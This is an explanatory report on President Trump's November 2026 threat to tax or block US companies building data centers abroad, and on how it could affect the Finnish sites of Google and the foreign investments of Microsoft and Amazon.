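# How Trump's November 2026 threat to penalize foreign data centers affects Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI

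## What did Trump threaten on November 20, 2026?

On Friday, November 20, 2026, President Donald Trump said at a White House news conference that US companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries. He gave no rate, starting date or legal basis. The companies with the most at stake are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The largest American technology companies operate data centers, which are buildings full of servers, in many countries. The boom in artificial intelligence (AI) has pushed the price of a single large site into the billions of dollars.

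### The words and their order

Trump held his first news conference since the midterm elections just after returning from Asia, where he met Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia, according to CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio stood beside him. The news conference lasted nearly an hour and a half, according to Rosenberg's *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (2026). Data centers were one of many topics, along with healthcare, tax breaks for film-makers and air traffic control.

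Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers in other countries, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He first said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." In his next sentence he said they could ("If they do that, they can"), and then he threatened the tax.

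Trump seems to have improvised the policy, or at least announced it before anyone had worked on it. According to Mollman, he called it "a breaking story" and admitted he had not yet mentioned it to his officials, then added, "But I'm telling them now." Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) reports that he also said "many of them are here".

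He also repeated the prohibition. "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," he said, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), and he promised "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it." He also said his administration would not allow a data center that a company wants to build in Finland. He did not name the company, though Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finland in September. The wording of these remarks is more certain than their order. The tax passage is one continuous quotation, but reporters arrange separate quotations by importance, so the Finnish remark could have come before or after the one about penalties.

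The statements conflict. If companies may build abroad as long as they pay a tax, the company with the Finnish project can pay it and continue. A complete ban on building abroad would leave nothing to tax. A tax too high for any company to choose to pay could come close to reconciling the statements, as could a general tax combined with case-by-case refusals, but Trump described neither.

### The reason he gave

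Trump's stated reason was that China "will take all of them". He did not explain what taking a data center would involve, but in the longer quotation that Inquisitr carried, he compared data centers with computer chips, saying "they allowed that to happen with chips and everything else" and "It's where we started going behind." He seems to have been worried that the industry would move overseas and not return, as much of the world's chip manufacturing moved to Asia.

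The comparison is loose. Much of the chip manufacturing that moved to Asia ended up in the hands of Asian companies, while a data center that Microsoft builds in Europe still belongs to Microsoft. At the same briefing, Trump also said that the United States is "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*). Both remarks can be true if one is about factories and the other about chip design, but he didn't make that distinction.

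"Take" could also mean "get the use of". A Chinese developer who cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data center in a third country. On the Monday before the briefing, the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict that kind of remote access. A tax on every foreign data center would be an imprecise way to restrict it, since even a site that serves only Finnish banks would have to pay.

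Both readings rest on the idea of a race. Trump calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins." *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump would join a new SI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "We're keeping it in this country."

Trump also wanted American communities to reconsider the limits on data centers that voters had just backed in ballot measures across the country. He said communities should demand money from the companies, "but don't shut them off," the Associated Press reported. He told reporters that data center builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved and that residents elsewhere get $10,000 each. He also predicted that local electricity costs would fall because the companies would build their own power plants.

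*Trump says he’ll block US companies from building data centers abroad* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Florida radio station WDBO, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will add 1 percentage point to US economic growth in 2026. The figure falls to 0.2 points once Goldman subtracts the imported chips and other goods that go into the buildings. Moving a data center from Finland to the US would therefore bring home the construction wages, but much of the money would still go abroad to pay for equipment.

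### What the White House put in writing

The White House published its official summary of the briefing, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), shortly before 9 p.m. Washington time the same day. Its headline is about "historic wins" and a possible healthcare deal. Stan read the summary the next day and found that it repeats the data center remarks, and that none of the White House's releases from that Friday sets out a policy. As of November 21, the threat consisted of spoken remarks and an official summary of them.

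Trump's remarks lacked many of the details that a formal order, bill or rule would need. An executive order would normally cite a law and direct an agency to act. A tax bill would need a rate and a definition of what it taxes, and an agency's rule would need to define which buildings and companies it covers. Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or try to act alone.

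### The six companies

Five of the six are hyperscalers, companies that run computing at the largest scale.

- Microsoft sells Windows and Office and rents out computing through its cloud service, Azure.
- Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, runs its search engine, YouTube and its Gemini AI models from its own data centers, and also rents capacity to others.
- Amazon owns Amazon Web Services, the cloud business on which a great many other companies' websites and software run.
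- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and builds mainly for its own services.
- Oracle began as a database company and now builds and leases data centers for customers that need AI computing, OpenAI among them.
- OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and mostly uses capacity that others build.

The first five all have data centers abroad already, according to Inquisitr.

Some of OpenAI's capacity comes from neoclouds, newer companies such as the British firm Nscale that rent out AI chips, often to the hyperscalers. Because a data center's builder, landlord and tenant can be different companies, it is hard to say whose data center it is.

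Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, or more than $400 billion in total. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Oracle's figure is harder to compare because its financial year ends in May. In December 2025, it told investors to expect about $50 billion for the year to May 2026. Capital spending is a poor measure of OpenAI's size because other companies pay for most of the buildings and chips it uses.

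These totals are worldwide and still growing, but the threat concerns only the part spent abroad. UBS economists cited by WDBO expect the largest technology firms to spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on data centers. Much of the building is in the United States, where Bragg counts 4,000 data centers in operation at the end of 2025 and almost 3,000 more under construction or planned.

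Headline figures for foreign projects need some care because a project can be announced, under construction or operating, and a company may never spend the sum it announced. A tax would also affect companies differently depending on whether they chose a foreign site for its cheap power or had little choice. Data residency rules, which are laws or contracts that require certain data to stay in a given country or region, can force a company to build there or lose the customer.

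### Four open questions

How much any of the six could lose depends on four things that Trump left open.

Trump's threat appears to cover only new data centers, not existing ones. He spoke of companies that "build" or "try and do it", and his one example, in Finland, is a proposal. CBS News summarized him as wanting to tax companies that "built" data centers overseas, which would include those already running, but the narrower reading is better supported because it rests on his own words. Even under that reading, it is unclear whether the threat covers sites already under construction or new halls at existing campuses. Operating sites also need new chips every few years, so a tax on equipment would affect them even if a tax on construction did not.

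The threat may cover all data centers or only AI data centers, which are built mainly around the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The Associated Press used the term "AI data centers" in the first sentence of its report, as did an earlier version published by ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). In the sentences that reporters quoted, Trump said only "data centers". His talk of winning at super intelligence suggests that he had AI in mind, but no official definition came with the threat. One would be hard to write because the same campus can store hospital records in one hall and run AI models in the next.

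A tax on AI training sites alone would leave a company far more room to adjust than a tax that also covered inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A company can train a model almost anywhere that has enough power and chips, but inference often benefits from being near users.

It is also unclear whether the tax would apply only to companies that build data centers or also to those that lease them. "Build" most naturally describes a company that puts up its own data center, but much of the capacity abroad belongs to landlords and neoclouds that lease it to American tenants. If only the builder pays, OpenAI might owe nothing on a site that a foreign company builds for it, and the hyperscalers would have a reason to lease where they now own. If the tenant pays too, the tax would cover much more capacity, and someone would have to decide how much of a shared building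 counts as the tenant's. Chips complicate this further, because a company can own the servers in a building it rents.

News organizations disagree on whether Trump threatened a tax or a ban. In the headline that WDBO carried, he promised to "block" companies. Bragg wrote that he would either block or tax them, and Inquisitr concluded that he had outlined a tax but not a complete ban. The tax reading is stronger for companies in general, because Trump said outright that they "can" build abroad, and the "tremendous penalties" he promised elsewhere could be a tax. The Finnish remark is the main evidence against this reading.

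A ban would end a project, while a tax would leave the company to decide whether the site was still worth building. The cost of a tax depends as much on what the government taxes as on the rate. For a hypothetical site that costs $10 billion to build and earns $1 billion a year, a 10% tax on construction would cost the owner $1 billion once. A 10% tax on earnings would cost $100 million a year, which many owners would pay and keep building. Companies also need a US export license to send controlled goods such as advanced chips abroad. Refusing that license could have the same effect as a ban, because the company could finish the building but would not have the chips to run it.

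## What is Google building in Finland and elsewhere, and why did Trump single it out?

Google plans to build data centers at three new sites in northern Finland and to expand the one it already runs in Hamina, on the southern coast. Trump objected to the project in September 2026, two months before he threatened to tax foreign data centers in general. In between, a Finnish regulator told Google to stop work at two of the three new sites, because the company had cleared forest before completing an environmental review.

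### The announcement of September 9

On September 9, Google (2026) announced plans to invest at least €13 billion (about $15.1 billion) in Finnish digital infrastructure in 2027 and 2028, which it called its largest single investment in Europe. That is roughly $7.5 billion a year, well under a tenth of Alphabet's planned worldwide capital spending for 2026.

News reports differ on the number of sites because some count only the new ones. Lehto, in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power*, counted three new data centers, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*, counted four sites. The new sites are in the municipalities of Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. The fourth is Hamina, where Google bought a former paper mill in 2009 and opened a data center in 2011.

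Each new site is likely to be a campus of several buildings. A 2025 review document on ymparisto.fi, the Finnish environmental administration's website, describes a plan for nine data center buildings on about 571 hectares in Muhos. Luonnonvarakeskus' *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025), a statement by Finland's natural resources institute, describes a plan for eight buildings on 405 hectares in Otanmäki, Kajaani. Together, the two sites would cover almost 10 square kilometers. The plans may have changed since, because Google's Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland, had not yet made a final investment decision on Muhos when the review document came out.

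Google did not say in its release how much power the sites would need. Several figures in the coverage could be mistaken for that number but measure something else. One is 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is the hypothetical new demand used in a study that Google commissioned. The study estimated that placing this demand in the Oulu–Kajaani region instead of the south would save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years (Frances and Vens, 2026, *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland*).

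Google has contracted a total of 629 MW of onshore wind power in Finland. Stanciuc reported this figure as new, but it includes earlier contracts. Google added projects from Valorem and Suomen Hyötytuuli in September but did not say how much of the total they account for. Wind farms produce well below their rated capacity on average, so 629 MW of turbines could not run a 629 MW data center by themselves. A 94 MW battery near Kajaani, due in late 2027, will store electricity but not generate any.

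Google's nuclear contract is with Fortum, the Finnish energy company that owns the Loviisa power plant. *Google invests $15bn in Finland and secures 500 MW power* (Cawley, 2026) puts the supply at 500 MW until 2050. Google agreed to buy electricity for 22 years, which gives Fortum a predictable income to pay for the work needed to keep the plant open. Loviisa produces about 10% of Finland's electricity and could not run beyond 2030 without that work. Frances and Vens note that Fortum had not yet decided on about €700 million of the spending needed. Google and Fortum also signed a memorandum on possible new reactors at Loviisa, but it does not commit either company to build any.

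It is also unclear how much of the €13 billion is for data centers. In the press release, Google listed its support for clean energy in addition to the €13 billion. But *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment* (Koley, 2026), a company blog post from the same day, included clean energy projects and economic partnerships in the sum. If the blog post is right, a tax on data center construction would apply to less than the full €13 billion.

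Google expects the project to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's economic output in 2027 and 2028, although it plans to spend at least €6.5 billion a year. The gap is probably due to imported equipment, mainly servers and chips. If so, a tax on the buildings alone would miss a large part of the investment, and taxing the equipment too would cost Google far more.

### Trump's post and the Finnish replies

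On September 14, five days after the announcement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "not happy" with Google's plan and wanted the company to change its thinking. He claimed that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland only because it found permitting too difficult in the United States, according to *Trump* (2026) in Kaleva, the regional newspaper for Oulu and northern Finland. He also dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world as a hoax. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) adds that he expected AI and data centers to do more for the economy than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. Neither outlet reported a threat of a tax or a ban at this stage.

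The post is the best evidence that Trump meant Google when he brought up Finland in November without naming a company. Microsoft and TikTok are also among the companies behind Finland's data center boom, according to *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (2026), an AFP report from Muhos published by The Express Tribune. But Google is the company whose Finnish plans Trump had already criticized by name.

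His reason had changed by November, when he talked about China taking the data centers. The two complaints call for different remedies. If American permits are the problem, the obvious answer is to issue them faster. A tax on foreign sites would make it more expensive to build abroad without making it easier to build at home.

The claim about permits is hard to verify because it concerns Google's motives, and the explanations from Google and Finland are self-interested too. Google said it had worked with Fingrid, Finland's national grid operator, to find places with spare grid capacity close to carbon-free power. *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, credited cybersecurity, clean energy and a growing AI industry. Difficult permitting in the United States may also have been a factor. Trump's word "only"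 is much harder to defend, because Google also said the Finnish sites would run services for European users.

Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo played down Trump's post, telling reporters on September 15 that he was not very worried because the investment benefited both countries. According to *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (Suopanki, 2026), Orpo saw no possibility of Google withdrawing, given its large contracts and commitments. He read the post as a message to an American audience and an attempt to improve conditions for investment in the United States.

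Orpo had reasons to sound confident. His government has made data centers a priority during record unemployment and slow growth, and Google says construction will support more than 37,000 jobs across the country. But his point about contracts has some merit, because if Google dropped the data centers, it would presumably still have to use or resell 22 years of nuclear power, or pay to end the contract.

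The same day, Stubb told AFP that the investment was good for relations between Finland and the United States, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026). He described his relationship with Trump as pragmatic and called Trump headstrong.

Google continued work at Muhos in the weeks after the post. AFP's report of October 4 describes excavators clearing the ground and trucks driving to and from the site. Work later stopped at the request of a Finnish authority.

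### Why work stopped in October

Finnish law requires an environmental impact assessment for projects of this kind. The developer has to study the likely effects and the alternatives before anyone makes the main decisions or begins substantial preparation. The assessments for Muhos and Kajaani were still under way when Google's contractors began clearing land.

On October 6, the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority (LVV) told Tuike Finland to stop work at both sites. The company had already felled trees, stripped topsoil, built site roads and changed ditches, according to LVV's press release (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026). LVV argued that such work weakens the assessment because it leaves fewer alternatives and fewer chances to prevent harm.

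The notice covers felling trees, excavating, quarrying, ditching, moving earth and building roads or storage areas. Google may continue with design, measurements, soil surveys and other minor work that is easy to reverse. The notice does not mention Vaala or Hamina.

LVV told the company to stop immediately, and by October 23 at the latest, until the assessments are complete. This was formally a request to comply with the law, not yet an enforceable order. LVV said it would consider enforcement, which it could back with a fine, if Tuike Finland ignored the request.

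The scale of the clearing is known only roughly. AFP reported that LVV was investigating the felling of more than 300 hectares at Muhos. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) attributes the widely repeated figure of 250,000 trees, also for Muhos alone, to an estimate by *The Guardian*. Google told AFP that the felling complied with Finland's Forestry Act and that it had surveyed the whole area so that it could protect the most valuable natural zones. The Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, which had asked LVV to intervene, said satellite images showed felling in places that should have been preserved. Even if the felling complied with forestry law, it could still have come too early for the assessment, which is LVV's objection.

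Google complied and had stopped work at both sites by October 12, but it reserved the right to carry out "stabilization" work with LVV's permission, according to *Google vastasi viranomaiselle* (Koskela, 2026). Two days later the company said it would resume only after the assessments were complete (Rahko, 2026, *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*), so it still intended to build a month after Trump asked it to reconsider.

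*Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* (Kallio, 2026) says the process could easily take half a year. That would keep the sites closed until about April 2027, several months into the two-year investment period.

The Muhos project faces other obstacles besides the assessments. In August, LVV received a report that water carrying soil was running from the site into the Oulujoki river. In September, Tuike Finland notified the agency of about nine kilometers of new ditches. It should have given at least 60 days' notice, but it had already dug most of them. The site lies in an area affected by black shale, which can acidify water and release metals into it when digging exposes the rock to air. The company's own monitoring had already found signs of acidification.

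On October 22, LVV demanded a detailed water management plan by November 5 and said the project needed a Water Act permit, according to Koskela's *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* (2026). It also asked the police to investigate. Work had not resumed when Trump made his threat on November 20, and four days later LVV allowed only essential water management at Muhos, according to Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026).

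The halt came before Trump's November threat, so the threat cannot have caused it. His September post is not a plausible cause either. LVV asked Google and the municipalities for information on September 18, four days after the post, but it had already received the report about the river in August, before Google announced the investment.

Finnish voters could also add to the cost. A citizens' initiative calls for stricter rules on data centers, including a fee to compensate society for environmental damage and the use of resources. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures in three days, enough to require a review, and Hong counted more than 96,000 by October 23. If both governments acted, Google could have to pay both Finland and the United States for building data centers in Finland.

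### Google's other large projects abroad

Google announced four other large foreign investment programs in the autumn of 2025. The table lists them alongside Finland and shows each program's stage when it was announced. Construction may have advanced since.

| Country | Main data center sites | Announced | Sum and period | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Visakhapatnam | October 2025 | About $15 billion, 2026–2030 | New campus, announced |
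| Germany | Dietzenbach and Hanau | November 2025 | €5.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Dietzenbach announced, Hanau operating |
| Belgium | Saint-Ghislain | October 2025 | €5 billion over two years | Expansion of an operating campus |
| United Kingdom | Waltham Cross | September 2025 | £5 billion over two years | Operating, newly opened |
| Finland | Kajaani, Muhos, Vaala and Hamina | September 2026 | At least €13 billion, 2027–2028 | Three new sites announced, Hamina operating |

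The sums are not directly comparable. The British figure includes research and engineering as well as buildings, and the German one includes offices. Google plans to spend almost the same amount in dollars in Finland and India, but over two years in Finland and five in India.

Timing explains better than size why Trump picked Finland as his example in November. Google had announced the Finnish project only ten weeks earlier, and Trump had already complained about it. The project's size did not set it apart, since the Indian program is about as large in total.

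By November 2026, more than half of the two-year periods in Britain and Belgium had passed, while the Finnish period had not begun. If Google kept to its schedule, it had already spent much of the money planned for Britain and Belgium, and a tax on future construction would not affect that spending.

### Which sites are most exposed?

If the threat covers only new data centers, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala are the most exposed of Google's sites, because nearly all the spending there is still to come. Visakhapatnam and Dietzenbach are also new, but Google started on them a year earlier. The data centers already running at Hamina, Hanau, Saint-Ghislain and Waltham Cross would not be penalized, though their expansions might be.

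An exemption for sites already under construction would be awkward for Google, which has defended the clearing at Muhos in Finland as lawful forestry. To claim the exemption in Washington, it would have to argue that felling trees and digging ditches there counted as starting construction, which is close to what its Finnish critics say. The halt makes Google's position worse because the longer it lasts, the more of the project will be unbuilt when a tax might begin.

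Limiting the tax to AI data centers would probably not spare the Finnish sites. Google used the words "AI infrastructure" in the headline of its press release, and it markets the Visakhapatnam campus as an AI hub. The company could point out that the Finnish buildings will also run Search, Maps and YouTube. How much that helped would depend on whether the government classified a whole campus by its main purpose or taxed only the share that runs AI.

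A tax on training alone would burden Google much less than a broader one. The services it lists for Finland, including Gemini, all involve answering users' requests, so the work it describes is mostly inference. Google has not ruled out training models there, and the same chips can often do both. To enforce such a tax, officials would need to know what the servers were doing, which would be hard to learn without the company's records.

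Google would struggle to argue that someone else is the builder in Finland. Its own subsidiary is developing the Muhos and Kajaani sites, and AFP reported that Google had acquired the land at Muhos. In India it works with two local companies, AdaniConneX and Airtel, so a tax that applied only to the company constructing the building might cover less of that project. A tax on the tenant or the owner of the chips would remove most of this difference between the Finnish and Indian projects.

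Finland is also the only place where Trump has said outright that he would not allow a project, so a general tax may not be the only risk there. Google does not have to decide immediately how to respond, because it cannot build at Muhos or Kajaani until the assessments end. By then there may be a rate, a law or an official definition to plan around.

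## What have Microsoft and Amazon committed to build abroad?

Microsoft and Amazon have announced foreign investments worth more than $200 billion in total, in more countries than Google has. Much of that money will pay for warehouses, wages, electricity and other things besides data centers. Microsoft rents much of its foreign capacity from other companies, so a tax on companies that build data centers might not cover all of it.

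### Microsoft's commitments

Microsoft announced four large foreign programs between September and December 2025, in the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Portugal and India. In 2026 it added a plan for the Gulf and a new site in Malaysia. The table shows each program's stage when Microsoft announced it.

| Country | Announced | Sum and period | Stage when announced | Owned or leased |
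|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | $30 billion, 2025–2028 | Operating sites, plus a new AI site at Loughton | Both; Loughton rented from Nscale |
| UAE | November 2025 | $15.2 billion, 2023–2029 | Operating and expanding | Partly leased, from the local developer Khazna |
| Portugal | November 2025 | $10 billion, from 2026 | Under construction at Sines | Rented from Nscale, on a campus owned by Start Campus |
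| India | December 2025 | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Operating and expanding | Both |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait | September 2026 | At least $10 billion, through 2030 | Mixed | Not disclosed |
| Malaysia (Johor Bahru) | November 2026 | No sum given | Announced | Not disclosed |

Of the $30 billion Microsoft committed to Britain, half is capital spending and half pays for its operations there. Its commitment to India also covers skills programs and ongoing operations, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*.

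The Gulf plan probably overlaps with the UAE one, so adding the two sums would count some of the money twice. Both plans cover the UAE from 2026 to 2029, and Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) quotes an executive on sustaining investments that Microsoft had already planned. Warner (2026) reports in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* that the Gulf money will also pay for subsea and overland cables, and sees the plan as a vote of confidence in the region after the Iran war.

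Microsoft announced the Malaysian site on November 4, about two weeks before Trump's threat. It will be a cloud region, a group of data centers that serves customers in one area, and Microsoft presented it as a service for businesses across Southeast Asia. Microsoft opened another region near Kuala Lumpur earlier in the year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft expands Malaysia cloud infrastructure* (2026). Malaysia may be a sensitive location because Trump's stated worry was China. Deutscher's *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (2026) points out that Chinese technology firms have reportedly trained models in AI data centers in Malaysia and other countries.

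### Amazon's commitments

On October 20, 2026, Amazon announced at a government investment summit in Berlin that it would invest more than €16 billion (about $18 billion) in Germany in 2027. The announcement comes from the press release *Invest in Germany Summit* (APA-OTS, 2026), and the dollar figure is from *Amazon plans to make a €16bn investment in Germany in 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some coverage misreported the sum or its purpose. Deutscher gave it as €18 billion, apparently by putting a euro sign on the dollar figure. Haranas's article on Amazon Web Services (AWS), *AWS Bets $18B On Germany AI Data Center Boom Amid Public Backlash* (2026), had the right currency but presented the whole amount as spending on AI data centers, although it also mentions satellite internet and logistics.

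Amazon's other large commitments date from 2024 and 2025, though it has since increased the Spanish one. Amazon rarely separates owned sites from leased ones in its announcements, so the table gives the part of each commitment meant for data centers.

| Country | Announced | Sum and period | Part for data centers | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (whole company) | October 2026 | More than €16 billion, 2027 | €4.8 billion for Frankfurt | Expansion of an operating region |
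| Germany (Brandenburg) | May 2024 | €7.8 billion, through 2040 | All | New region, operating since January 2026 |
| Spain (Aragón) | May 2024 | €15.7 billion through 2033, later raised to €33.7 billion | Nearly all | Expansion of an operating region |
| United Kingdom | June 2025 | £40 billion, 2025–2027 | Part of a separate £8 billion plan for 2024–2028 | Expansion of an operating region |
| Australia | June 2025 | A$20 billion, 2025–2029 | All | Expansion of operating regions |
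| India | December 2025 | $35 billion, through 2030 | Not stated; a 2023 plan set aside $12.7 billion | Expansion of operating regions |
| Saudi Arabia | March 2024 | $5.3 billion | All | New region |

Amazon's British and Indian commitments are the least useful for estimating its data center spending. The British one includes new warehouses and the redevelopment of a film studio, and the Indian one covers all of Amazon's businesses there, including online shopping. The Australian and Spanish commitments are mostly for cloud infrastructure. Amazon has run data centers in Aragón, Spain, since November 2022.

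The Brandenburg site belongs to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service for European customers who need to keep their data under European control. Amazon plans to spend more than €7.8 billion on it, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*.

AWS already ran regions in Bahrain and the UAE before it announced the Saudi one. Drone strikes damaged its data centers in both countries in March 2026, during the Iran war. Repairs would be hard to classify under a tax on new data centers, because they involve new construction at an existing site.

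### What the German sum pays for

Data centers can account for only a small part of a headline sum. In the German announcement, €4.8 billion of the €16 billion (30%) is for expanding the AWS region around Frankfurt.

The other €11.2 billion or so covers Amazon's delivery network, its satellite internet service, German television productions and a second robotics and AI research lab in Berlin. Stanciuc lists upgrades to six warehouses, 24 rocket launches and more than 15 productions for Prime Video. Amazon has not said how it will divide this money, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Invest More Than €16 Billion in Germany in 2027* (2026). Some of it is probably wages, since Amazon's release lists jobs among its investments.

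The data center share could be slightly higher than 30%, because Amazon did not say whether the €16 billion includes the Brandenburg site. If Amazon spends the €7.8 billion for that site evenly through 2040, it would spend about half a billion euros in 2027, which would raise the share to roughly a third.

A tax on construction would cover even less, because the €4.8 billion has to pay for equipment as well as buildings. Amazon did not give a split, but Microsoft's accounts offer a rough guide. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, shows that the original cost of its servers, network equipment and software grew by $83 billion that year. The cost of its buildings and improvements, which include offices, grew by $45 billion. If Amazon spends in the same proportions in Frankfurt, about €1.7 billion will go to buildings, roughly a tenth of the headline sum.

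What a tax applied to would therefore matter a great deal. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, Amazon would owe:

- €1.6 billion if the government mistakenly taxed the whole announcement
- €480 million if it taxed all the spending on the Frankfurt region
- about €170 million if it taxed only the buildings.

A company's announced investment can also include running costs. In 2024, Amazon said it would spend €8.8 billion through 2026 to "build, maintain, and operate" its Frankfurt sites. A tax on construction would not normally apply to the staff, repairs and electricity that Amazon pays for to maintain and operate them. Amazon says the newer €4.8 billion is for expansion, but it may also include some running costs.

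Even so, the new plan is a large increase. The €8.8 billion averages about €2.9 billion a year for 2024 to 2026, compared with €4.8 billion in 2027. Amazon's expansion in Frankfurt would be at its fastest just as a tax might begin.

Amazon's *AWS fact sheet Germany* estimates that the Frankfurt region adds €33.8 billion to Germany's economic output from 2014 to 2026. This figure is not the amount Amazon is spending there.

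### Money already spent in the UAE

All of Amazon's €16 billion for Germany is for 2027. Microsoft's $15.2 billion for the UAE includes spending since 2023, according to Nukta's *Microsoft boosts UAE footprint with AI, skills and data-center investments*. Microsoft expected to have spent almost half of it by the end of 2025, less than two months after the announcement. Microsoft broke the sum down as follows.

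| Use | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | $1.5 billion | None |
| Capital spending on data centers | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion |

Only the $5.5 billion, 36% of the headline sum, is future spending on data centers. More than a fifth of the 2026–2029 period had passed when Trump made his threat, so if Microsoft spends evenly, a little over $4 billion remained to be spent.

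Microsoft had reason to announce the larger number, since a host government wants to hear about jobs and training as well as buildings. Microsoft (2025) presented the $15.2 billion as an investment in both technology and talent, and promised to teach AI skills to one million people in the UAE. But the number makes Microsoft look more exposed to a tax than it is, and it could lead Trump to think that far more construction has left the United States than really has.

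### How much of each company is abroad?

Microsoft's annual report also shows its exposure abroad. Customers outside the United States accounted for $161.0 billion of its $331.8 billion in revenue (49%). Microsoft also had $175.2 billion of its $475.5 billion in long-lived assets (37%) and 47 million of its 112 million square feet of property (42%) in other countries.

None of these figures is the share of Microsoft's data centers that is abroad. The property figure includes offices and research sites, and a square foot of office is worth far less than one full of AI chips. For the asset figure, Microsoft assigns each asset to the country of the company that controls it, so equipment in one country could count toward another. The asset total also includes $138 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets, which a tax on data centers would not affect. Much of that amount came from buying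 companies such as the games publisher Activision Blizzard.

The asset figures are better for showing a trend. Microsoft's long-lived assets were already growing faster in the United States than abroad before Trump threatened to penalize foreign construction. In the year to June 2026, they grew by $70 billion in the United States and $33 billion elsewhere, and the foreign share fell from 38% to 37%.

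Revenue may affect Microsoft's response more than assets do, because nearly half of its sales come from foreign customers. Some of those customers use data centers in the United States, but others need their data kept nearby, so Microsoft would risk losing some of that revenue if it moved everything to the United States to avoid the tax.

Amazon's accounts are less informative because they don't show how much of AWS's revenue comes from abroad. Companywide, customers outside the United States accounted for about $200 billion of Amazon's $638 billion in sales in 2024, or 31%, but AWS brought in only $108 billion of the total. AWS's foreign share could be well above or below 31%, since retail and cloud computing are very different markets.

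### How leasing changes who would pay

Microsoft leases 64% of its space abroad, or 30 million of 47 million square feet, compared with 37% of its space in the United States. Its largest leased foreign properties are in ten countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India. Its largest owned foreign properties are in China, India, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden.

A hyperscaler can get a foreign data center in three main ways. It can build its own, lease a building from a developer and install its own servers, or rent AI capacity from a neocloud, which also supplies the chips. The neocloud may itself lease the building from someone else. The table shows who would owe a tax under each arrangement, depending on whom the government chose to tax.

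| Arrangement | Tax on the builder | Tax on the owner of the chips | Tax on the user of the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company builds its own site | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler |
| Company leases a building | Developer | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler |
| Company rents from a neocloud | Developer or neocloud | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |

The effect of a tax on Microsoft's project in Sines, Portugal, could depend on who is taxed. Start Campus owns the site, and Nscale supplies the chips that Microsoft rents. Neither Start Campus nor Nscale is American, and Trump threatened only US companies, so a tax on builders or chip owners might raise nothing from Sines. A tax on users would make Microsoft pay.

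If an American neocloud supplied the capacity instead, it would owe the tax but would probably try to recover the cost through higher rent. It could charge Microsoft if the contract had a clause passing on new taxes, but would have to absorb the cost if the contract fixed the price.

In the UAE, Microsoft leases data centers that Khazna builds, but it can own the servers inside. If it does, it would owe a tax on chips but not one on construction. The government agreement behind the project covers export controls, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans to invest 15USD billion*, so the US government already has some influence over those chips.

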